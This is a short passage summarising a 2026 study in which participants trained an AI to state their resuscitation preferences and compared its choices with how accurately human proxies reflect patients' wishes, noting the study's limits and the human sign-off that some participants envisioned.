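In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) studied a much more personal medical decision. Fifteen people trained an AI to choose whether doctors should try to restart their hearts if they became too ill to decide for themselves. Across five scenarios, including incurable cancer and a family dispute, they agreed with 86.7 per cent of the AI's choices. Earlier research cited in the paper found that human proxies get patients' wishes wrong in about a third of cases. The comparison is rough, because the participants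 had only just told the AI what they wanted and none of them was facing the decision for real. Some imagined the AI as an aid to thinking or as an advocate that could defend their wishes if relatives disagreed. Others would let it act as their proxy if a person signed off its decisions.
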